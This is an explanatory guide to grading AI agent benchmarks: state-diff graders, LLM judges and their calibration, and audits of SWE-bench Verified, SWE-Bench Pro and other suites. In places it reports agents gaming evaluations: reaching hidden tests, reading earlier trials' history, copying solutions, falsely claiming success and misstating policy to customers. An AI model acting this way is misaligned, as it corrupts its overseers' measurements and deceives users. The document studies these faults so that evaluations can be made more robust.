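For the refund task, the grader can copy the database before and after the trial and list every difference. In the code below, 77 is the number of the support ticket:

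```python
def passes(before, after, log):
    changes = diff(before, after)   # every record added, edited or deleted
    refunds = [c.new for c in changes
               if c.table == "refunds" and c.new
               and c.new.order == 1042 and c.new.status == "completed"]
    allowed = {("orders", 1042), ("tickets", 77)}
    allowed |= {("refunds", r.id) for r in refunds}

    return (sum(r.cents for r in refunds) == 9800
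            and all(r.card == before.orders[1042].card for r in refunds)
            and identity_check_precedes_refund(log)
            and after.tickets[77].status == "closed"
            and all((c.table, c.id) in allowed for c in changes))
```

The last line checks that nothing else changed. It uses a list of permitted changes, because a list of forbidden ones would miss any damage the author did not anticipate. The comparison leaves out the logs, since every action adds to them. Amounts are in whole cents to avoid rounding errors.

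### What the checklist found

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that won academic awards, and scored ten of them against the checklist. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The researchers then measured the effect of several flaws.

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Impossible tasks expect an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
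| KernelBench | Tests omit many kinds of input | Correctness overestimated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable language-model grader | Performance overestimated by 1.4 to 5.2% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can reach the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent underestimated by 28 points |

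These effects are not comparable. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld are errors in the measured performance of real systems. The 38 percent for τ-bench is the score an agent can get with no ability at all. It doesn't mean that real agents' scores were 38 points too high, because a capable agent legitimately earns the same credit by correctly refusing the impossible requests.

Applying the checklist also takes judgement. The study's main text criticizes WebArena for not validating its language-model grader, but the appendix gives WebArena the point for that item.

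The researchers also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, their own benchmark of attacks on web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for a particular command, which showed that the agent had written the command but not that the database had executed it. This fault had inflated performance by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents succeeded at another type of attack every time, which led the researchers to find a shortcut in the network. Success rates fell by 10 percent after they closed it.

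Other developers have since made corrections too. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes repaired airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the repairs came from an audit by Amazon. ServiceNow reviewed every WebArena task for its corrected release, *WebArena-Verified*, and removed substring matching and the language-model grader. According to the accompanying paper, *WebArena Verified*, the repairs reduced false rejections by about 11 percent for one agent. OSWorld also has a verified edition, and *OSWORLD 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 web services so that their layouts can't change. The KernelBench and SWE-Lancer figures are for the versions that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025.

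### Testing the grader

An evaluator can find many of these faults before any agent attempts the task by running the grader on outcomes whose correct verdicts are known. These outcomes should include the reference solution, the result of doing nothing, several plausible mistakes, and correct solutions that use a different method from the reference. The table shows such tests for the refund code.

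| Outcome | Correct verdict | Code's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $98 (reference solution) | Pass | Pass |
| The agent does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| The agent reports a refund but makes none | Fail | Fail |
| A refund of $90 | Fail | Fail |
| A refund of $98 on the customer's other order | Fail | Fail |
| A refund of $98 before the identity check | Fail | Fail |
| The right refund, plus a new delivery address on order 1042 | Fail | **Pass** |
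| Refunds of $90 and then $8 | Pass | Pass |
| The card company declines the first attempt and the second succeeds | Pass | **Fail** |

The code has two errors. First, it permits any change to the record of order 1042, when it should permit only a change to the refund status. The written criterion has the same gap because it forbids changes only to other orders, and the evaluator should amend both the criterion and the code. Second, the code treats the record of the declined attempt as an unexpected change, although no money moved. Saving these nine outcomes makes it easy to repeat the test whenever the grader changes.

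An agent that does nothing should fail every task. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, ran such an agent and recorded 0 successes in 397 tasks. When the right response is to refuse, the grader needs to check more than whether the database is unchanged, because an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *WebArena Verified*, for example, requires a structured reply with an explicit status code.

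The next step is to run the grader many times on one saved outcome, which exposes checks that depend on the clock, the network or the order of rows. Resetting the environment and running the reference solution again exposes faults in the setup. If a check wrongly fails 5 percent of the time, 20 repetitions will miss the fault 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), while 60 will miss it only about 5 percent of the time. When every check must pass, ten independent checks that each fail at random 1 percent of the time will reject almost 10 percent of correct outcomes.

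Rerunning a benchmark's graders on the same outputs can change its published scores. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, reran the graders of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark on saved outputs. Some failures became passes and some passes became failures, including some that scored zero the second time.

The evaluator should also check whether an agent can pass by interfering with the evaluation. To guard against this, the evaluator should keep the tests and reference answers where the agent can't read or change them (T.5), clear everything left over from earlier trials (T.4), and grade only after the agent has stopped. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the saved history of previous trials. A person or a second agent can then try to pass without doing the work, and any success points to a fault in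 the evaluation. The evaluator should also investigate suspicious patterns in the scores, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks (T.10).

### Should the grader check the steps as well?

A grader can also check the transcript for required steps. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require a fixed sequence of tool calls. Its own coding example, meant to demonstrate the full range of graders, requires the agent to use a file-editing tool, so an agent that fixed the bug from the command line would fail.

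A check that ignores the steps can pass an agent that broke a rule, as long as the final state is right. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often this happened on τ-bench. Three models attempted each task four times, and GPT-5 then judged every transcript on six points, including whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described it accurately, and done what it said it had done.

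| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: no violation | Airline: all successes | Airline: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the domain. Counting only successes without a violation reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on the retail tasks.

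The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. They did not do the same for the successes it had cleared, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. GPT-5 was also judging its own transcripts as well as those of other models. The method disqualifies a success for any violation, however minor.

Many of the violations were false statements about policy or data rather than faulty steps in the usual sense. In the airline tasks, such statements made up 35 percent of GPT-5's violations, 65 percent of Kimi's and 55 percent of Mistral's. A customer who hears the wrong refund amount has had a worse outcome, even if the database is correct. Cao and colleagues therefore show both that the steps matter and that a database check covers only part of the outcome.

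In some tasks, the steps are the only evidence that the agent did the work, because a correct number looks the same whether the agent calculated it or made it up. Sediqin and colleagues traced the answers in recorded passes and found that all five agents they studied had some passes with no traceable calculation.

The refund grader handles this by checking the log only for the step that the policy requires, an identity check before the first refund. An evaluator can write many rules as conditions of this kind, such as "no refund above $100 without a manager's approval". These conditions catch violations and still accept routes that nobody foresaw. Rules about what the agent tells the customer are much harder to express in code.

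Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, that combines the two methods. Code checks the state first, then a language model judges qualities such as the clarity of the message, but the model can't overturn a failed state check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and all 19 errors were false rejections. The researchers acknowledge that this result does not prove their design better than the graders they audited, since the tasks and models differed. The errors also created a gap between two models that the experts scored equally. Experts passed Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 on 66 of 70 tasks each, but the grader's strict checks passed Sonnet on 66 and MiniMax on 62.

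### Pass or fail, or partial credit?

A grader with several checks can require an agent to pass all of them or award points for each. Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer is better than one that fails immediately. *OSWORLD 2.0* divides each task into an average of 27 checkpoints and scores the final state against them in any order. The best agent tested completed 20.6 percent of the tasks but earned 54.8 percent of the points. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high, so partial credit could still distinguish agents that would have received nearly the same low score under pass/fail scoring.

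Partial credit can also reward useless work. Suppose each of the four conditions in the refund criterion is worth 25 percent. An agent that does nothing earns 25 percent, because no other record has changed. One that verifies the customer's identity and closes the ticket without refunding her could earn 75 percent, although she is worse off because her request is now closed. Conditions that an agent satisfies by doing nothing should earn no points, and breaking one should cancel the points earned elsewhere. The remaining weights should reflect how much each part matters to the user, which is often a matter of opinion.

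Partial scores are usually less noisy than pass/fail scores. A score between 0 and 1 with mean *m* has a variance of at most *m*(1 − *m*), and pass/fail scores always reach that maximum. But partial credit can shrink the difference between two agents if both earn the easy points and only one completes the task. In that case, the lower noise may not help to tell them apart.

A customer who asks for a refund needs the whole job done, so the main score should be the share of trials that pass every check. The partial score is also useful for finding where agents fail and for comparing agents that rarely finish. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports both and treats completion as the primary result.

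## Grading with a language model or a person

The code that checks the refund can confirm that the customer has her $98 back, but not whether the agent explained the refund clearly or blamed her for the problem. An agent can do either in many different words, so the grader has to understand the message. The grader can be a person or a language model, which evaluators call a judge. Anthropic regards human experts as the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive, so it recommends using a judge where code can't do the grading and having people check the judge's work.

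A language model judge may do only a small share of the grading. Sediqin and colleagues note that Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, uses judges in under 7 percent of its workflows. A small suite may not need a judge, since a person can read 50 refund replies in an afternoon. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge only when there is too much material to grade by hand and people would largely agree on the verdicts.

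### Turning a rubric into questions

A rubric is the written standard that a model or person applies when grading. "The reply is professional and clear" is a poor rubric because two readers may want different things from a professional reply. Anthropic's example for a refund task is more specific. Its criteria include whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Readers could still disagree about whether "We apologize for any inconvenience" shows empathy.

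The evaluator can instead list what a good reply contains and ask about each item separately. Suppose the customer's kettle arrived cracked, and refunds take five working days under the shop's policy.

| Quality | Question | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Does the reply say that the refund is $98? | "Your money" is not enough |
| Explanation | Does it say that the money will go to the original card? | "The card you paid with" counts |
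| Explanation | Does it say how long the refund will take? | It must give a number of days or a date |
| Accuracy | Do its statements about the order and the policy match the records? | The judge receives both records |
| Tone | Does it apologize for the cracked kettle? | An apology for "any inconvenience" does not count |
| Tone | Does it avoid suggesting that the customer caused the damage? | Asking for a photo is not blame |

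A judge might call the reply "Your refund is on its way. Please handle items with care in future" polite and clear, but it gets a yes only for accuracy.

The agent must be able to learn these requirements from the shop's service guidelines. The evaluator also has to decide which answers affect the verdict. If a reply must pass all six questions, and each question wrongly fails 3 percent of good replies, the judge will reject about 17 percent of them. One solution is to fail a trial only for a false statement and report the other answers separately.

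Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each quality. This should prevent a warm tone from influencing the verdict on the explanation, but Anthropic gives no measurements of the effect. Caban's survey of agent evaluations offers indirect support for narrow questions. Caban and three language models independently classified 55 papers. They agreed closely on whether each paper reported any agreement statistic that corrects for chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834. (Alpha resembles kappa but works with any number of raters and with missing answers.) On the broader question of whether each paper's statistics suited its design, their estimates of the share of faulty papers ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 percent. That question was also harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that splitting a rubric helps. An evaluator can test this by grading the same hand-labelled replies both ways and comparing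 the errors.

Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent an answer. It again gives no measurements, but a study of human raters suggests that uncertain verdicts are worth setting aside. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers rated research proposals and stated their confidence. A co-author said on the forum LessWrong that the researchers agreed with outside colleagues more often than chance only when they had first discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. A model may be better or worse than these researchers at recognising its own uncertainty.

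Discarding the trials that the judge marks "unknown" can bias the success rate. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 trials, passing 540, failing 360 and answering "unknown" on 100. Without the unknowns, the success rate is 60 percent. If a person then finds that 30 of those 100 trials succeeded, the rate over all 1,000 is 57 percent.

### Why voting corrects only some errors

An inconsistent judge gives different verdicts on the same transcript. To measure this, the evaluator grades each saved transcript several times and counts how often the verdict changes. A biased judge repeats the same error, such as favouring long replies, so repeated grading makes it look reliable. Only a comparison with a trusted verdict, usually a person's, can reveal the bias.

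Majority voting reduces inconsistency by making the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge is wrong about a transcript 10 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent of the time. But if the agent confidently describes a refund it never made, and the judge accepts the claim 90 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 97.2 percent of the time.

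The table shows the expected number of errors on 100 transcripts, of which 90 are clear and 10 are misleading in this way.

| Verdicts per transcript | Errors on 90 clear transcripts | Errors on 10 misleading transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Majority of 3 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Majority of 9 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. Arawjo had six models from six providers score 860 essays by students learning English, then averaged their scores. The essays covered four topics. Trained human raters' average scores didn't differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.47), but the models' did (*p* = 0.0002). On a five-point scale, the models scored essays about being busy 0.15 points higher than the human raters did, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points lower. The models ran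 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so inconsistency doesn't explain the result.

An evaluator who suspects a bias can sometimes cancel it. For example, a judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first, so the evaluator can present them in both orders and average the results. To find biases that nobody suspects, the evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones.

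### Calibrating the judge by hand

The evaluator draws a random sample of trials, and an expert grades them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should exclude any transcript that the evaluator used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. The judge will probably grade those transcripts unusually well, so including them would make its errors look rarer than they are.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 trials by one agent and passes 530 of them. An expert grades a random 100 of the same trials, with these results:

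| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: success | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Expert: failure | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The false-rejection rate *r* is 9/60, or 15 percent, and the false-acceptance rate *a* is 2/40, or 5 percent. Both calculations divide by the expert's totals. Dividing by the judge's totals would give the chance that a particular verdict is wrong, which changes with the agent's success rate even if the judge stays the same.

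The observed pass rate is *q* = *a* + *p*(1 − *r* − *a*), the same relation by which grader errors shrink a difference between agents. We subtract *a* from both sides and divide to find the true success rate:

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*) = (0.53 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = 0.60

If we knew *a* and *r* exactly, the 1,000 verdicts would give a 95 percent interval for *p* of about 56 to 64 percent. But we estimated *r* from only 60 successes, with a standard error of 4.6 points, and *a* from only 40 failures, with a standard error of 3.4 points. An error of one point in *r* moves *p* by 0.75 points, and an error of one point in *a* moves it by half a point. Including these errors widens the interval to about 52 to 68 percent. Raising the number of verdicts from 1,000 to a million would narrow it by less than half a point.

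With 30 labelled trials, the interval would run from about 46 to 74 percent, and even that may be too narrow. Such a sample would contain about 12 failures, and there is a 54 percent chance (0.95¹²) that the judge would grade all 12 correctly, in which case the evaluator would estimate *a* as zero.

A poor judge magnifies these errors because it makes the formula's divisor, 1 − *r* − *a*, small. In Fiedler's study of biology answers, the divisor was only 0.09 for one judge's verdicts on Gemma's answers, so an error of one point in *q* would move the corrected rate by about 11 points.

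Comparing two agents requires the judge's error rates on each of them. If both corrected scores have a margin of error of 8 points, the margin on their difference is about 11, so a five-point difference can remain undetectable even after the correction removes the judge's bias.

### Combining many judge verdicts with a few human ones

The correction uses the expert's labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the fact that 60 of 100 randomly chosen trials succeeded, which is direct evidence about *p*. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. For a success rate, it can be written as:

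estimate = *h* + λ(*q* − *q*ₛ)

Here *h* is the success rate in the hand-labelled sample, *q* is the judge's pass rate on all trials, and *q*ₛ is the judge's pass rate on the sample. Suppose the judge had passed 55 percent of all trials but 53 percent of the sample. The sample's success rate is then probably a little low, and the estimate should be higher than the expert's 60 percent. If the weight λ is 0, the judge's grades have no effect, and if it is 1, the estimate rises by the full two percentage points. The evaluator estimates λ from the data. For the table above, the best value is about 0.77, so the estimate would be 61.5 percent.

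The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If people label *n* of *N* trials, Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge as:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

In the example, ρ² is 0.62, so the 100 labels are worth about 225. Grading more trials with this judge can raise that to at most about 260.

The next table gives approximate 95 percent margins, in percentage points, assuming the same judge, 1,000 trials and a true success rate of 60 percent. The 1,000 trials include the labelled ones.

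| Trials labelled by hand | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 | ±14 | ±11 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±8 | ±6 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±4 | ±4 |

The error-rate correction can use labels from an earlier run, or from a sample with extra failures, as long as the judge's error rates are the same, while prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the trials whose success rate it estimates.

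Arawjo built the method into evalstats, a free Python package that corrects nine standard statistical tests. To check the corrected tests, Arawjo simulated judges with many combinations of bias and random error. Each test had 2,046 scenarios in which the groups did not really differ, and each scenario ran 200 times. A sound test should report a false difference about 5 percent of the time. The corrected tests stayed close to that rate, while tests on the raw judge scores often far exceeded it.

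A judge that agreed closely with people could still produce false findings. When scores were on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest at agreement levels of about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is likely because such a judge makes few random errors, so a statistical test easily detects its small but consistent bias, which then looks like a real difference. For pass/fail verdicts, the risk fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false differences about 37 percent of the time.

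Given these results, a judge that meets an agreement threshold may be worth using, but its raw scores still need correction. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory evaluations and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Arawjo sets a threshold based on efficiency instead, and considers a judge too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. When ρ² was 0.4, adding the judge to the human labels was equivalent, on average, to having about 1.6 times as many human labels.

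On the student essays, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.31), using 30 human-scored essays per topic. The estimated differences had hardly changed, but the test now accounted for their uncertainty. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of essays and found a false overall difference in 5 percent of them. Using the human scores alone would have guarded against false differences just as well, but adding the judge improves the chance of detecting real ones, by about 9 percentage points on average in simulated comparisons of three groups.

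The correction can also reveal a difference that the judge's scores miss. In an example with artificial data, instructions to write plainly improved the feedback from an interview-practice tool by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge was biased towards longer text and rated the plainer version 0.08 points lower. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate showed an improvement of 1.43 points. When Arawjo repeated the example with new random data, the correction changed the verdict in about 63 percent of cases, so 15 labels will often be too few.

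Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each agent, and anyone comparing agents on the same tasks should label the same tasks for all of them. If the judge and the expert agree on every labelled trial, the method treats the judge as perfect, which a small sample can't establish. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements per agent, one in each direction, and disclosing them. The package's main comparison function can't yet combine the correction with repeated trials of the same task.

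### How reliable are judges on agent transcripts?

A judge that scores essays well may score agent transcripts badly. An essay contains everything the judge needs to score it, but a transcript may include dozens of tool calls, and the agent's final message may contradict them.

Few evaluations report enough to judge how reliable their grading is. Of the 55 papers in Caban's survey, 26 gave no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Of the four agent benchmarks Caban examined in detail, three graded only by a fixed rule. The fourth used a language model for part of its grading, and Caban found no published comparison between that model's verdicts and human ones.

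In one of the few measurements, cited by Sediqin and colleagues, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested judges on agents that claim success when the environment shows that they failed. No judge scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would score 0.5. According to Sediqin and colleagues, the judges relied too heavily on the agents' confident language. Majority voting would not remove this kind of error.

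Judges have done better at some other tasks. Cao and colleagues confirmed nearly all the policy violations that GPT-5 flagged in τ-bench's airline transcripts, although they did not check how many it missed. But the error rate of Crayton's judge varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a judge that is accurate on one question may not be accurate on another.

Sediqin and colleagues responded to the problem by giving judges less to decide. To find false claims of success, their system reruns the benchmark's grader on the saved output, then uses fixed rules to compare the result with the agent's final message and reach a verdict. Models only label evidence, for example by rating how serious a failed check is, and a label counts only if at least two of three votes support it. In the refund task, code can likewise look up the amount refunded and give it to the judge, which only has to decide whether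 the reply states it correctly.

### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the expert's verdict as correct. *TASTE* covers a task on which experts often disagree. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to choose the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

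Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on about 53 percent of pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, the preferences they were strongly confident in matched other researchers' preferences 68 percent of the time. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated agreement to 77 percent.

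The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.2 points, so even Fable 5's result is just under two standard errors above chance.

These models may still be good judges of research. A score on *TASTE* measures agreement with a particular group of researchers, and a model that disagrees with them might sometimes be right. Suppose that each pair does have a better proposal, and that the benchmark's labels and a second researcher both identify it with probability *c*, making independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

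*c*² + (1 − *c*)² = 0.77

This gives a *c* of about 0.87. Under these assumptions, a model that always chose the better proposal would score about 87 percent, because about 13 percent of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers share a mistaken preference, more of the labels would be wrong, and that model would score lower.

The comparison with people also needs care because the researchers discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, and the models did not. In the LessWrong discussion, the author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models perform worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The pairs of proposals were also filtered, so a model that scored 77 percent would match a researcher on pairs where others had a strong and clear preference. Its score would be weak evidence of how it handles closer choices, on which the researchers may not agree with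 one another either.

For a task like this, an evaluator can report how often an agent's choices match those of experts, and how often the experts agree with each other. To find out whose choices are better, someone would have to carry out the proposed research and compare the results.

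## Auditing the tasks before trusting the scores

In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Three engineers examined each task, and OpenAI kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test. Less than two years later, OpenAI audited some of them again and found faults in 82.

Clear criteria and tested graders reduce the number of broken tasks, but some faults show up only after agents have attempted the suite. An audit examines those attempts to find the remaining faults.

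### Choosing which tasks to inspect

Auditors rarely have time to read every transcript, so they start with tasks whose results look odd, such as those that no agent passes. With few trials, this could easily be bad luck. If five agents attempt a task once each, and each has a 20 percent chance of success, all five will fail about a third of the time. OpenAI had 64 runs of its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified, so a task that o3 could solve 5 percent of the time would have only a 4 percent chance of showing no passes.

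It is also suspicious when weaker agents pass a task and stronger ones fail it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive a test for this from the common practice of summing up a model's ability in one average score. If the average captures everything the results reveal about ability, the chance of passing a task must follow the Rasch model:

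P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*))

Here θ is the agent's ability and *z* is the task's difficulty. A more able agent then has a better chance on every task, so the results on each task should correlate positively with the agents' total scores. A negative correlation suggests that something other than ability is determining the task's results.

Suppose six agents score 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent on the rest of the suite, and only the three weakest pass a particular task. The correlation between passing that task and scoring well on the rest is −0.88. A task that penalises agents for stopping at exactly the stated score, as some of METR's did, could produce this pattern. Chance could also produce it. If ability made no difference and three of the six agents passed, they would be the three weakest one time in 20. A sound task can also have a negative correlation if it needs a skill that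 the stronger agents lack.

Truong and colleagues applied such statistics to nine question-answering benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84 percent of the flagged questions. No single statistic found all the known faults in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Agent suites are harder to screen because they often have results from only a few agents. The correlation also can't be calculated for a task that every agent fails, because the results don't vary. The auditor therefore has to look for both warning signs.

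### Finding the cause

The next step is to rerun the reference solution on each suspicious task. It may have passed when the author wrote the task, but websites and software packages change. If it now fails, the agents' failures reveal little until someone repairs the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs SWE-bench Verified on its own computers, leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably there, some because their tests need network access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that agents had solved 11 of the 16 in another setup.

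A task can be flawed even if its reference solution passes the tests. In the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the instruction never mentions. The reference solution passes because it defines that function, but an equally good solution that uses another name crashes the tests.

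Running the grader on other correct solutions, as with the refund task, can expose this kind of fault. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a coding benchmark in which nearly half of the 100 tasks come with alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions that the grader has to classify correctly.

The auditor then reads transcripts to check whether the outcome of a failed trial satisfied the instruction anyway, and whether the agent did the work in a successful one. On a SWE-bench Verified task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it passed because it remembered that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

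Transcripts need to include everything the agent saw. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, had two language models judge 150 failed trials with and without the screenshots. With the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 14 correct outcomes that the grader had rejected, and Claude Sonnet found 10. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 and Claude Sonnet found 6.

With this evidence, the auditor decides what caused the verdict.

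| Cause | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task was possible, and the grader would have accepted a correct outcome | An agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times, although the screen never changed |
| Instruction | It omits or contradicts something the grader requires | The instruction describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Environment | Nobody could do the task in this setup | A task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that reports no battery |
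| Grader | It contradicts a clear instruction | The instruction asks for molecules in a chemical notation, but the grader searches for drug names |

Some faults fit more than one row. For example, the pylint task would work if the instruction named the function or if the tests didn't depend on the name. BenchGuard, the automated auditor in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), counts several problems as one fault if a single repair would remove them all. When the instruction and the reference solution conflict, BenchGuard assigns the fault to the instruction by default, because that is where task authors most often forget to state their assumptions.

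Disputed cases go to a second reviewer, who should form an opinion before reading the first reviewer's. For SWE-bench Verified, a separate team rechecked every problem that an engineer had flagged.

### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent sees the report and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees, which accompanied the original developer's fix. Those tests were meant to check that particular fix, so they may depend on details that another correct solution would not share.

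OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint example. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instruction. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

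The 59.4 percent rate does not represent all 500 tasks, because OpenAI selected the 138 it audited for being hard to pass, and broken tasks are often hard to pass. The 82 broken tasks it found make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If 5 percent of those were also broken, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20 percent. Even the minimum is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5 to 10 percent error rate. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

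If the 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI suspected that the solutions were in the model's training data, and used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce details of some bug reports or their fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

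### SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and agents' attempts, and OpenAI then examined the flagged tasks in two ways.

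In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its own environment, where they could run the tests and check whether the surrounding code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers examined each task, and based on their verdicts, 249 tasks were broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

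The faults fell into four groups: tests that were too strict, instructions that omitted requirements the tests enforced, misleading instructions, and tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose the last of these as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by AI agents.

Agents pass many of the broken tasks. The leading model's score of 80.3 percent means it passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Tests that cover too little could explain up to 69 of the 105. In the remaining 36 or more, the model met a hidden or misleading requirement, perhaps by guessing it from the surrounding code or because it had already been exposed to the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding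 test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Scale Labs, which built SWE-Bench Pro, does not appear to have replied publicly. In late October 2026, the benchmark's official page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, still ranked models by score and did not mention the audit. The page describes three points at which people check or improve each task. At one of them, they check that the tests are relevant and give consistent results, but a relevant, consistent test can still reject a correct solution.

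### Recorded failures of computer-use agents

Dong and colleagues audited individual verdicts instead of whole tasks. They sampled 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software, and checked whether the agent had really failed in each case. Two language models judged all 150 cases. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's.

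| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct outcome rejected | Task could not be completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 |

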